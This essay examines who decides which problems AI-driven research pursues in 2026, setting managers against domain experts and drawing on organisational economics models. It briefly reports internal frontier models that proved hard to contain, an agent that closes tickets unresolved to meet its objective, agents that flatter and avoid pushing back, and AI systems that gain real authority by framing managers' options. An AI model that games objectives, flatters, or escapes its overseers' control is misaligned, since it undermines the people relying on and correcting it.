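# Managers or experts: who decides what AI-driven research pursues

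## Who decides what research gets done

A research agenda is the set of questions that an organisation or a field chooses to work on, and the order in which it takes them. Governments, universities, foundations and companies all pay for research, and someone in each decides which projects to fund. How far these decision-makers should defer to scientists is an old question, but it took a new form in 2026, when artificial intelligence (AI) models began to solve research problems that specialists had been unable to solve for decades. Companies own the most capable models, which the industry calls frontier models, and people inside those companies decide what the models work on. Critics, many of them mathematicians, argue that commercial priorities now override the judgement of people who know the field.

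### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Until very recently, no model could solve an important open problem, so nobody had much reason to fight over which ones a model should attempt. In mid-2025, djbinder recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the headline news was that models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had gone unproved for more than 150 years. Alpöge worked with Anthropic's Claude models. By then OpenAI had published results on hundreds of open problems.

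Anthropic and OpenAI both used models that nobody outside the companies could use. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they offer the public. Staff were debating whether future frontier models should ever be released. Their safety concerns arose because the models have proved very hard to contain or control in internal tests.

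The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects ordinary business incentives to push the same way. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he argues that releasing a model requires safeguards, cloud partners, legal review and extra training for chores such as slide design, all of which slow a company that mainly wants the model to help build the next one. This is a forecast from incentives, and there is some evidence against it. When OpenAI announced its October results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it wrote that it was working to release the model behind them. Even a delay of months matters, though, because those with early access may solve famous problems first.

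In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) complains that fellow mathematicians keep asking what will happen to mathematics, as if they were spectators, and urges them to ask what they want to happen. Whether they can get what they want depends on who decides what research gets done.

### Managers, experts and decision rights

In the dispute over who decides what AI-driven research pursues, a manager is anyone who allocates money, staff or computing power and answers for the organisation's results. A domain expert has training in a field and can judge which of its questions are deep, difficult or useful. One person can fill both roles, so the usual description of the dispute as one between managers and experts is misleading if it suggests two separate groups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a doctorate in physics. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind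 and led it for many years, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Mark Chen, OpenAI's Chief Research Officer (2026), oversees its work on language models and on reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward.

Experts also join the companies. In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, and announced a few hours later that he was joining OpenAI, as Coda Story reported. He can judge a theorem as well as before, but he may now answer to different people. Expertise is also narrower than a job title suggests. A physicist who runs an AI company is a layman in most of the sciences its models can be applied to.

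Decision rights are the authority, on paper or in practice, to choose what people and models work on. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) shows that people can have great expertise without decision rights. Its members are nine eminent mathematicians and physicists. OpenAI approached some of them about an external advisory board, but they chose, with OpenAI's agreement, to form an independent group instead. They are unpaid, offer advice to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics, and state that they have no decision-making power at any of these companies. In practice, a junior mathematician employed by a company has more say over the research agenda than AGMAI does if she can start a model on a problem she chooses.

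### Three decisions that the debate mixes

Complaints about what AI companies "pursue" tend to run together three decisions, which may involve different people and different motives.

A company chooses which outside scientific problems its models work on. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model behind its October release about 4,000 open problems, which someone had to select. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) says that the company evaluates its models on open research problems during development. A problem can therefore be chosen because it is a good test of the model, regardless of its mathematical interest.

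A company also decides which AI research to staff and to supply with compute, the computing power that trains and runs models. Compute is limited, and customers, experiments and scientific projects all compete for it. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports OpenAI figures that show the scale of internal demand. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of AI agents for every human working day, and the median researcher's daily model use came to more than $600 at the prices outside developers pay. The domain experts in this decision are the company's own AI researchers, including those who work on safety, and mathematicians have little part in it.

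A company also controls who outside it may use its models, and how soon. OpenAI has offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free use of its best ChatGPT models, but the offer did not include the internal model that produced the October results.

Outside access to a frontier model can cancel much of the effect of the company's choice of problems. A mathematician who can use the model herself picks her own problem, so the company's priorities hardly matter to her. If the company keeps the model internal, it alone chooses the problems. Companies also restrict access and choose problems for different reasons. Withholding a model for fear that someone will use it to build a weapon is no evidence of how well a company judges which theorems are worth proving. A company that judges this very well may still give its safety researchers too little compute.

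### What a result is worth, and to whom

The critics' case rests on a distinction between private value, what a result is worth to the organisation that pays for it, and scientific value, what it is worth to the field and to society. In a post quoted by Liberty, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, said the model Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage while it was not generally available, and credited it with moving some plans forward by six months. That kind of private value shrinks when others get the same tool. Scientific value mostly grows when others get access, since a method that nobody else can examine is of little use to a field. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three hard competition problems, but the methods did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal for more than a year, as the mathematician Jim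 Portegies pointed out to Scientific American.

Neither kind of value is easy to measure, so people use proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for the goal. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration that Tao (2026) posted, 25 Fields medallists describe solving problems as a proxy for the real aim of understanding.

AI companies rely heavily on one kind of proxy, the benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks they use to score and compare models. A benchmark can draw on expert judgement and still limit which questions get considered. *About FrontierMath* explains that the research group Epoch AI asked mathematicians to help sort the unsolved problems in its *FrontierMath* collection by significance. But the collection only includes problems whose solutions a computer program can check. That rules out any question whose best answer would be a new theory or a better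 definition, however highly the mathematicians rate it.

A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in a language, such as Lean, that a computer can check line by line. According to Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Alpöge's formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an archive of 17 million lines of Lean. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) explains that machine checking appeals to companies because a computer can generate and check vast numbers of problems without human involvement, which gives an almost unlimited supply of feedback for training AI. A successful check establishes that a theorem is true, but not whether it was worth proving.

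### The argument in five premises

In these terms, the critics' argument is roughly as follows. The last two steps are also conclusions, but each adds enough to the argument to need separate evidence.

1. A few companies control the best AI models.
2. What rewards those companies differs from what has the most scientific value.
3. Managers, who answer for those rewards, hold the decision rights.
4. The research agenda therefore departs from the one that domain experts would choose.
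5. Science or society loses by the departure.

This is a reconstruction. The mathematicians' own writing comes closest to it in the Leiden Declaration, which warns that people may come to prioritise questions because machines can handle them, and not because experts judge them significant. The Declaration also complains that mathematicians have a role in academic and public policy but "no comparable role" in corporate decisions.

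Even if managers rank problems differently from experts, they may still choose the same ones, because the two rankings can agree at the top. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, would come first or nearly first on most mathematicians' lists, and a publicist who knew no mathematics would also pick it.

### What would confirm or refute each premise

The premise that a few companies are in control is the easiest to test. It fails if outsiders can do the same research with models that anyone can buy or download. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a chart from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to compare Anthropic's internal models with its public ones day by day from late February to late September 2026. The internal models led by an average of about five points on the chart's capability index. That index is a poor guide to whether a model can prove theorems, so a better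 test would be to give the public models the problems that the internal ones have solved and count how many they solve. The length of the lag also matters, because if comparable models reach the public three months later, the company has gained little beyond first choice of the problems.

Private value clearly differs from scientific value, but the size of the difference matters more. Measuring it would take two rankings of the same problems, one by reward to the company and one by experts. Substitutes for the expert ranking can easily mislead. The website behind ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having language models compare them in pairs, and its makers warn that the outcome is "not an expert consensus". Leech and colleagues count 90 of those 500 among the problems in OpenAI's October release. But the ranking gives credit for fame, and a manager looking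 for headlines would also pick famous problems, so the overlap doesn't show whether OpenAI chose well or chose for publicity. The critics would have better evidence if companies had a record of passing over problems that experts rate highly but that are awkward to check by machine or to explain to a newspaper. If no such pattern turned up across several fields, the difference between private and scientific value would be real but unimportant.

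An organisation chart shows little about who decides what research gets done. One would need to know what happens when a staff scientist and a manager disagree, and how often the scientist wins. A mathematician did the work on the Riemann proof, but that alone does not show who chose the problem or approved the compute. Several employees told Mills that they fear executives will choose profit over safety. Their position gives the fear some weight, but the fear is about the release of models rather than the choice of scientific problems, and it is weaker evidence than a record of past decisions would be.

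Managers may in fact override experts, but for reasons that have little to do with profit. Hofer (2026), in *Who Will Lead Mathematical AI?*, recounts that Japan joined the Genesis Mission, a programme of the US Department of Energy, on condition that AI for mathematics be a priority. This suggests that it might not have been one otherwise. Hofer speculates that institutions of this kind plan around missions and deliverables, and warns that mathematicians may be invited only after the important decisions have been made. The Department of Energy has no shareholders, so if public agencies like it turn out to neglect the same questions as companies do, commercial reward is not the cause, or at least not the only one.

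Showing that the agenda departs from what experts would choose requires a list of experts' choices, and mostly no such list exists. The cleanest way to make one would be to ask experts to rank problems in advance, without knowing which ones the company had picked. Even then, one would have to decide which experts to ask. Within days of the medallists' declaration, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that their objections "will not age well", in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen's employer has a stake in the matter, but Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and a member of AGMAI, also declined to sign. If experts disagree widely, every possible agenda departs from what some of them would choose, so the claim is informative only if companies' choices fall outside the range of expert opinion.

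The hardest premise to establish is that something is lost, because a strange agenda harms nobody if it adds to what scientists would have done anyway. The average result in OpenAI's October release took about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost between $100 and $1,000. Failed attempts add to the cost, but if the total is anywhere near this, a badly chosen problem wastes little money, and a company could work on the problems experts would choose as well as its own. The money also might not have gone to a better agenda otherwise, since a company that could not pursue its own ends might not pay for the research at all.

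Any harm to mathematics would probably come from something other than wasted compute. The medallists think that producing true-or-false verdicts in bulk could "destroy fertile ground", since mathematicians use problems to train students and develop ideas. In the years after a wave of AI proofs, one could check whether people build on the results and whether students still enter the affected fields. OpenAI reports that one of its earlier results, a disproof of a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, has already inspired further work, which is a small piece of evidence against the medallists' concern. Inside AI companies, by contrast, compute used for one line of research is unavailable to another, so a wrong choice directly holds back the neglected line. If that line is safety research, the harm may extend to people who never use the model.

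## Giving the decision to managers or to scientists: what economic theory predicts

The critics assume that research suffers when managers hold the decision rights. Economists have worked out conditions under which it does, and others under which it improves. Of the two models that matter most here, one explains how a manager's power to overrule can discourage the people she relies on for ideas. The other explains why it may be better to let scientists choose their own work early in a project and to direct them later. Both models predate AI that can do research, and both assume a researcher who cares what he works on.

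### How the power to overrule weakens effort

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Someone with formal authority lacks real authority when she knows too little to use it. A manager who cannot tell a good project from a bad one does best to approve her scientist's proposal, as long as their interests are not too far apart, because she might pick a worse project herself.

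In their model, a manager and a scientist face at least three projects that look identical at the outset. Some would be so bad for one or the other that neither would choose blindly. The manager's favourite is worth B to her, and the scientist's favourite is worth b to him, in skills or career prospects, for example. Each can put effort into investigating the projects. The manager finds out what they are all worth with probability E and the scientist with probability e, and each can raise that probability by working harder. If the scientist's favourite goes ahead, the manager gets on average a fraction α of B. If the manager's favourite goes ahead, the scientist gets on average a fraction β of b. The higher α and β are, the more closely their interests agree.

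When the manager has formal authority, she picks her own favourite if she knows the payoffs, and otherwise approves the scientist's proposal, if he has one. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, they can expect:

- manager: EB + (1 − E)eαB
- scientist: Eβb + (1 − E)eb

When the scientist has formal authority, he picks his own favourite if he knows the payoffs, and takes the manager's suggestion if only she does:

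- manager: eαB + (1 − e)EB
- scientist: eb + (1 − e)Eβb

These payoffs show how much the scientist gains by finding out which project he prefers. If the manager has authority, he gains (1 − E)b, because his knowledge is useless whenever she has her own. If he has authority, he gains (1 − βE)b, which is more. Suppose b is 10, β is 0.4 and the manager knows the payoffs half the time (E = 0.5). The scientist then gains 5 from knowing if the manager decides. If he decides, he gains 8, since he gets 10 with the knowledge and would get 2 on average without it. He will therefore search harder when he has authority, even if his pay is the same.

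In this model, the manager overrules the scientist only when she knows of a project that is better for her. This still does harm, because he anticipates being overruled and puts less effort into looking for projects. Her gain from investigating, (1 − αe)B, grows as his effort falls, so she investigates more, which reduces his incentive to search even further.

The scientist may also withhold early information that would make the manager's own investigation easier. Aghion and Tirole show that he gains by sharing it only if β is greater than e, so a capable scientist who expects to dislike her choice is better off saying nothing. If the two agree about everything (β = 1), his incentive to search is the same whoever decides.

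Whether the manager gains by giving up the decision depends heavily on how much she knows. If her knowledge is fixed, the payoffs above imply that she gains only if the scientist's chance of finding his project rises by a factor of more than α(1 − E)/(α − E). When α is 0.8, a rise of about 7 percent is enough if she knows the payoffs 20 percent of the time, but the rise must be more than 60 percent if she knows them 60 percent of the time. Once E reaches α, no rise is enough. Aghion and Tirole therefore expect managers to keep decisions in areas they know from long experience, and to give away those that are unfamiliar to them or that matter much more to the subordinate.

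This suggests that managers at an AI company will control AI research closely and leave mathematics to mathematicians, because many of the managers know AI well but few could rank the open problems of number theory. The prediction also depends on α. If the company wants headlines or a hard test for its next AI model, and its mathematicians want to build theory, the problems they prefer may be worth little to the company. The manager then has a reason to keep the decision even though she knows less about mathematics.

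A manager can also encourage initiative without giving up the formal right to decide. If she supervises too many people, she investigates each one's work less, and her subordinates try harder. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the best size for a firm always leaves the manager overloaded in this way. They remark that promising to play golf instead of supervising would not have the same effect, because the promise would not be credible. Tying pay to profit also helps, but only where someone can measure the profit.

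### Free scientists first, directed scientists later

Research usually involves a sequence of decisions, and Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, ask who should have the right to decide at each step. The traditional case for publicly funded science is that firms do too little basic research because they cannot charge for everything others learn from it. Aghion and colleagues deliberately set this argument aside and assume that firms can buy and own an idea at any stage. In their model, a university differs from a firm because it makes a binding promise that scientists will choose their own work. A firm cannot make that promise, because once it has hired scientists it will want them to work on whatever pays best.

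An idea must pass through several stages to become a product worth V. At each stage a scientist studies what the previous stage produced and discovers which of two approaches he would enjoy. Only the practical approach can take the idea to the next stage, and it succeeds with probability p. The scientist prefers the practical approach with probability α (not the same quantity as Aghion and Tirole's α). Nobody, including him, knows his preference in advance. He could earn R in another occupation. Having to follow the approach he likes less costs him z, the cost of being directed.

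A university pays him R and lets him choose. A firm always orders the practical approach and must pay R + (1 − α)z, because with probability 1 − α the order will go against his taste. Let Π be the value of reaching the next stage, which at the last stage is simply V. The current stage is then worth:

- in a firm: pΠ − R − (1 − α)z
- in a university: αpΠ − R

The difference between the two is (1 − α)(pΠ − z), so the firm does better exactly when pΠ > z, meaning that the chance of success times the value of the next stage exceeds the scientist's cost of being directed. The base wage R and α both drop out of this condition. The firm's order matters only when the scientist would not have chosen the practical approach himself, and in that case it gains pΠ and costs z.

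Π rises from stage to stage because each success brings the product closer. A line of research may therefore pass from university to firm but should never go back, even if the chance of success varies between stages. Aghion and colleagues imagine a drug worth $10 billion that depends on ten stages succeeding in a row. If the chance that the last nine stages all succeed is one in a thousand, success at the first stage is worth about $10 million, and a $100,000 difference in each scientist's yearly salary begins to matter.

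### A three-stage example

Suppose a line has three stages, a final value of 100 and a 0.5 chance of success at each stage. A free scientist stays on the line with probability 0.6, the base wage is 2 and the cost of being directed is 10. The firm's wage is then 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.

The calculation works backwards from the last stage. At stage 3 the firm expects 0.5 × 100 − 6 = 44 and the university 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 − 2 = 28, so the firm should have that stage. Reaching stage 3 is therefore worth 44. At stage 2 the firm expects 0.5 × 44 − 6 = 16, against 11.2 for the university. At stage 1 the university does better, expecting 2.8 against the firm's 0.5 × 16 − 6 = 2. The condition gives the same answer, since pΠ is 50 at stage 3, 22 at stage 2 and 8 at stage 1, and only the stage 1 value is below 10.

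| Stage | Firm, cost of being directed 10 | University, cost 10 | Firm, cost of being directed 0 | University, cost 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (last) | 44 | 28 | 48 | 28 |
| 2 | 16 | 11.2 | 22 | 12.4 |
| 1 (first) | 2 | 2.8 | 9 | 4.6 |

This result is a limited defence of academic freedom, because the university is the better choice for stage 1 only in that its scientists cost less to employ. The product appears 7.5 percent of the time when a university runs that stage, and would appear 12.5 percent of the time if the firm ran all three.

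Aghion and colleagues get a result more favorable to universities when they let the number of scientists vary and give each an independent chance of success. In their eight-stage example, the best arrangement leaves the first three stages to universities and yields a product 7.8 percent of the time. If firms take over after the first stage, the figure falls to 4.4 percent, because a firm has to pay its scientists and so hires only about two for stage 2. University scientists cost nothing in this example, which strongly favors universities in the comparison.

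The wage gap in the three-stage example is also much too large. Aghion and colleagues cite Stern, who compared job offers made to the same newly qualified biologists and found a difference of roughly 20 to 30 percent of salary. They show that a university can keep a line going one stage earlier than a firm only if αz > R. If firms pay 25 percent more, α must exceed 0.8, meaning free scientists would have to stay on the line more than four-fifths of the time, which is a high share for people hired to follow their interests. Aghion and colleagues reply that Stern could observe only scientists willing to consider both kinds of job, and that others would refuse a firm at any salary. Firms also have to pay supervisors, whom the basic model leaves out.

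### When the researcher is an AI model

Aghion and colleagues did not consider a researcher that demands no freedom, but one can represent an AI model that way by setting z to zero. The rest of this paragraph is an inference from their model, and nobody has tested it. The firm now pays only the base cost of 2, read as the cost of running the AI model, and the last two columns of the table show that it wins every stage. Other numbers would give the same result, because the condition reduces to pΠ > 0, which holds whenever the next stage is worth anything. The 2008 argument for academic freedom depends on scientists' taste for freedom, so it gives no reason to leave an AI model undirected.

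However, zero may be too low. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) accepts that an artificial agent has no interests of its own, so the usual conflict between employer and employee is absent. But the agent pursues the objective as written, and one told to resolve customers' tickets quickly may close them unresolved. People then have to check the work. In the three-stage example, if checking costs more than about 3.4 per stage, stage 1 goes back to the university. A formal proof is easy to check, but a new definition needs an expert's judgement.

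The calculation also omits ideas that scientists find when they depart from the planned line of research. In the basic model the alternative approach is worthless, but Aghion and colleagues extend the model so that a scientist who takes it may start a new line of research. The condition for handing a stage to a firm becomes pΠ > z + D, where D is the average value of taking the alternative approach. With z at zero and the other numbers unchanged, a university would again be the better place for stage 1 if D were above 11, and for stage 2 as well if D were above 24.

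This argument is weaker than it looks. Firms in the extended model ignore detours because the new lines of research are too far from a product to justify the higher wages firms pay. A firm pays no such premium for an AI model, so it could afford to pursue the detour itself. It would still need to recognise a promising detour and find a way to profit from it, and there is some reason to doubt that it would do either. Aghion and colleagues cite a study of 49 venture-backed firms, only one of which changed its core line of business, though they admit that this is hardly a sharp test. *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, by Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, later applied the model's predictions to mouse genetics.

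AI models may also produce fewer detours in the first place. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) analysed 219,655 research ideas that AI agents generated across 12 broad fields. The ideas did not appear to widen the range of scientific exploration much, even though developers designed the agents' frameworks to encourage exploration. However, the agents generated these ideas from existing literature, and an AI model that works on a hard problem for days might stumble on more detours.

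A company might try to make up for this by running many copies. Whether that helps depends on how independent the copies' chances of success are, an assumption that Aghion and colleagues vary in their model. If ten researchers each have an independent 10 percent chance of success, at least one succeeds 65 percent of the time, but if they all succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 10 percent. Copies of one AI model presumably fall somewhere in between. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) includes a simulation of a field in which greater use of AI raises output but also makes errors more alike across studies and suppresses more null results. In the simulation, a mix of people and AI does better than full automation, and the best share of AI is lower in mature fields, where evidence is already plentiful. These results are only illustrative because the simulation's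 parameters are not fitted to data.

The three-stage calculation's other large omission is the value of results that others could build on. It counts only the value of the final product, so a method that helps a hundred other laboratories adds nothing to it. In the 2008 model, universities publish their research, while a firm buys exclusive rights to an idea. That model does not cover an AI company that publishes a theorem but keeps the AI model that found it private. People also learn from doing research, in ways that reach others. In the model of *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a person's effort to solve her own problem also adds a little to what her community knows. AI advice can replace that effort, and the community then loses the contribution, a loss that no single manager has much reason to count.

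### Who should direct the AI model

Setting z to zero favours directed research, but it does not show that a company manager should do the directing. In the basic stage model, the boss always knows which approach is practical, so the model does not address who knows best. A university mathematician with enough compute could also direct an AI model, and would gain just as much from its having no taste for freedom. The choice between her and the manager depends on who can tell good projects from bad ones, which Aghion and Tirole studied.

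In their terms, an AI model is an unusual subordinate because a manager can overrule it as often as she likes without discouraging it. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) builds on this kind of theory and proposes continuously adjusting an AI model's authority as evidence about the model comes in. The same policy would discourage a human scientist, who has little reason to search if a manager can withdraw his authority at any moment.

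AI models may weaken the incentives of the human experts who still work alongside them. If an AI model makes it easier for a manager to learn about any field, E rises and the expert's reward for finding a good project, (1 − E)b, falls. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if experts who check an AI model's output are paid only for the accuracy of the result, the cost of motivating them to do the work grows without limit as the AI becomes more accurate. A checker's effort matters only when the AI has made an error, and a checker who submits the AI's answer unread will nearly always be right. An employer can avoid this problem by paying for something other than accuracy.

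The manager may also have less control than she thinks. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI and argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. If an AI model draws up the shortlist of open problems, the manager who picks from it has made only part of the decision. She also cannot count on the model to tell her that her favourite problem is dull, as a good scientist sometimes will. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), AI agents may be reluctant to challenge or reject a request because they tend to flatter and to follow instructions.

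Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, nevertheless expect AI to move decisions towards headquarters. They start from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planning fails because much of what people know is local and hard to pass on. They think AI weakens this argument by turning local knowledge into data that headquarters can own and by letting headquarters process far more of it. In their simplest case, central ownership is more efficient if λ > 1 + 3α. Here λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the return on a local manager's efforts, and α, which has a different meaning from before, is the share of the uncoordinated return that she could achieve alone. If she could achieve a fifth of it, central ownership is more efficient only if coordination raises the return by more than 60 percent.

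Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) take their examples mostly from shops. One is Mrs. Fields Cookies, which in the 1980s used a central computer system to tell each store when to bake and when to hand out free samples. They presented the work at a September 2025 workshop, and their slides list OpenAI as one of Hitzig's affiliations.

A mathematician's sense of which problem will open up a field is harder to centralise than a baking schedule. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people keep an advantage in rare cases with little data, and problems that open up a field are rare by definition. They expect the advantage to shrink as AI improves. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) model AI as an aid to search and treat human judgement as indispensable where data are sparse or a choice involves trade-offs. But they assume this from the start, so their model cannot settle the question.

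In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that AI could just as well decentralize decisions. Goldfarb points out that headquarters has tacit knowledge too, and that AI could pass it to people outside. One person with AI might then do the work of a department. In research, a mathematician could then pursue a large problem without a company's engineers. Goldfarb adds that the effect "depends critically on widespread access", and finds no specific reason in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's paper why access should be limited. AI companies have since limited access by keeping their strongest models in-house.

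## How commercial rewards select research problems

A company that keeps its strongest model in-house has to choose the model's problems itself, and it can hardly choose them for the money a proof will earn. After OpenAI disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances in May 2026, the computer scientist Cal Newport remarked in an email, included in Marcus' *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, that few markets are smaller or less lucrative than academic mathematics. The rewards for solving a mathematical problem must therefore come mostly from people who have no use for the theorem.

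### What a company gains from a solved problem

The most visible gain is publicity. Newport suspected that OpenAI's experiment had more to do with marketing a new model than with advancing mathematics. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that OpenAI later presented new results on decades-old problems in the week it released GPT-6 Astra. The timing fits Newport's suspicion but is weak evidence of motive, because any company launching a model would describe what the model can do.

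Solving an open problem is also evidence of a model's capability. Few customers or investors can follow the proof, but they understand that mathematicians had tried for decades and failed. Companies use such problems to assess their own models, too. OpenAI tried its model on a collection of Erdős's problems to find out whether advanced models can contribute to frontier research. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the OpenAI researchers Sébastien Bubeck and Ernest Ryu regard mathematics as the key test of progress toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. Open conjectures make good tests because they have definite answers that nobody could have copied into the training data.

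Famous results probably also help with recruitment, since the Leiden Declaration lists intellectually stimulating work among the attractions of industry, along with high pay and computing resources. Companies also compete with each other for these results. Axios reported that by September an unreleased version of Claude had made a major improvement on old work related to the Riemann hypothesis, and Google had announced advances of its own. The first to prove a theorem gets nearly all the credit, so rivals have good reason to start with the famous problems.

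OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* gives a less commercial reason, describing mathematics as a fundamental science whose discoveries may have many applications. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson partly agrees in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). He knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expects some to follow if mathematicians come to understand the ideas behind them. Those uses could take years to appear, whereas a company gets publicity on the day it announces a result.

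None of these rewards has to be large, because attempts are cheap. OpenAI put the total cost of the tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) needed to find ten earlier solutions at roughly $2,000, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. At that price a company can attempt almost any problem that someone, often an expert, has already stated precisely. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how the mathematician Thomas Bloom collected Erdős's problems on a website and worked out the most sensible version of those Erdős had left ambiguous. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site went from "open" to "solved", although some of the solutions turned out to be years old. Bloom hoped to clear away the obscure problems and be left with a core of interesting, difficult ones, but he also made the problems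 unusually convenient for AI companies, perhaps without intending to.

### Why checkable problems are attractive

A solved problem can also help train the next model. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a checker marks each attempt, and training adjusts the model so that it produces more attempts like the successful ones. A mathematician may take days to mark a single attempt, but a computer can quickly check a proof written in Lean.

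Mathematics can be valuable to an AI company that sells nothing to mathematicians. The Leiden Declaration notes that the strategy of training AI on theorems often depends on the assumption that skill at proving them carries over to reasoning in general. If it does, practice on theorems improves a product that lawyers and programmers will pay for. Proposing better definitions doesn't provide the same practice, because a field may need ten years to find out whether a definition is good.

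Companies need automatic checking less than this account suggests, though. They apparently need a precisely stated problem more than a machine that can check the answer. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview on the venture capital firm's website, describes how a three-person team reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad by using reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify, without formal verification tools. Leech and colleagues found that only 42 percent of the results in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean proof. Even a complete proof establishes only the statement written in Lean, and when Leech and colleagues published their analysis four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that those statements matched the original problems.

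Academic mathematicians favour precise statements too. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls announcing what he considers his best theorem in a remark on a slide, just as he was leaving mathematics to run a start-up. He hoped that someone younger would work it out properly, but by claiming the result he had removed the incentive for anyone to write it up. In such an economy, mathematicians get much more credit for stating and proving a theorem than for making it clear. A company that counts theorems has copied this habit from the experts, so commerce is only partly to blame for it.

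### Strong rewards for one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. They considered a dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Opponents said teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills the tests cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a fixed wage can be better than any bonus based on test scores.

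Their simplest case is a builder who renovates a house. He divides his time between working carefully and finishing on schedule, and the owner can measure only the second. He is willing to work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage, and because both tasks tire him equally, he will divide those hours however she asks. The renovation is worthless to her without some careful work. If she offers any bonus for punctuality, he earns more by spending all his time on finishing on schedule, so she gets a worthless renovation on time. She therefore does better to pay him a fixed wage with no bonus.

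In less extreme cases a small bonus is best. Suppose the employer can measure the first task perfectly and the second not at all, and the worker does some of each. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus per unit of effort on the first task then reduces to

B₁ − kB₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of effort on each task, and k is the effort that the second task loses when the worker puts one more unit into the first. Suppose an extra hour spent solving problems is worth 5, an extra hour spent explaining solutions is worth 8, and each extra hour of solving takes half an hour from explaining. The best bonus is then 5 − 4 = 1. An employer who forgot about explanation would pay 5. If each hour of solving took five-eighths of an hour from explaining, the best bonus would be zero, however accurately she could measure solving.

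Press coverage and investment reward an AI company in something like the way the bonus rewards a worker in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Reporters and investors can see that an AI system has solved a famous problem, but they mostly cannot tell whether the paper explains why the theorem is true. The employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model can cut the bonus when she sees it doing harm, but nobody sets the rewards of publicity, so nobody can cut them. The company can still keep its mathematicians from neglecting explanation, for example by paying them a fixed salary and asking them to write clearly.

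A little evidence suggests that explanation has suffered. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) posted on Mastodon, Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the October paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it. This is one reader's opinion of one paper, and people also write unreadable papers.

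As a remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. AI companies could solve problems and leave university mathematicians to explain the solutions, though Bessis's experience suggests that few would get much credit for it. The arrangement also assumes that solving a problem takes nothing away from people who work on understanding, which Tao (2026), a Fields medallist, doubts. He points out that anyone can invent endless open problems but most of them teach nothing, and he compares the situation to a country short of drinking water in the middle of an ocean. If good problems are that scarce, a company that solves one may leave mathematicians with less to learn from.

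### How Goodhart's law differs

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, rewards can do harm even when the measure is perfectly accurate. Goodhart's law is about measures that become inaccurate because people act on them. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, in work on monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces this wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

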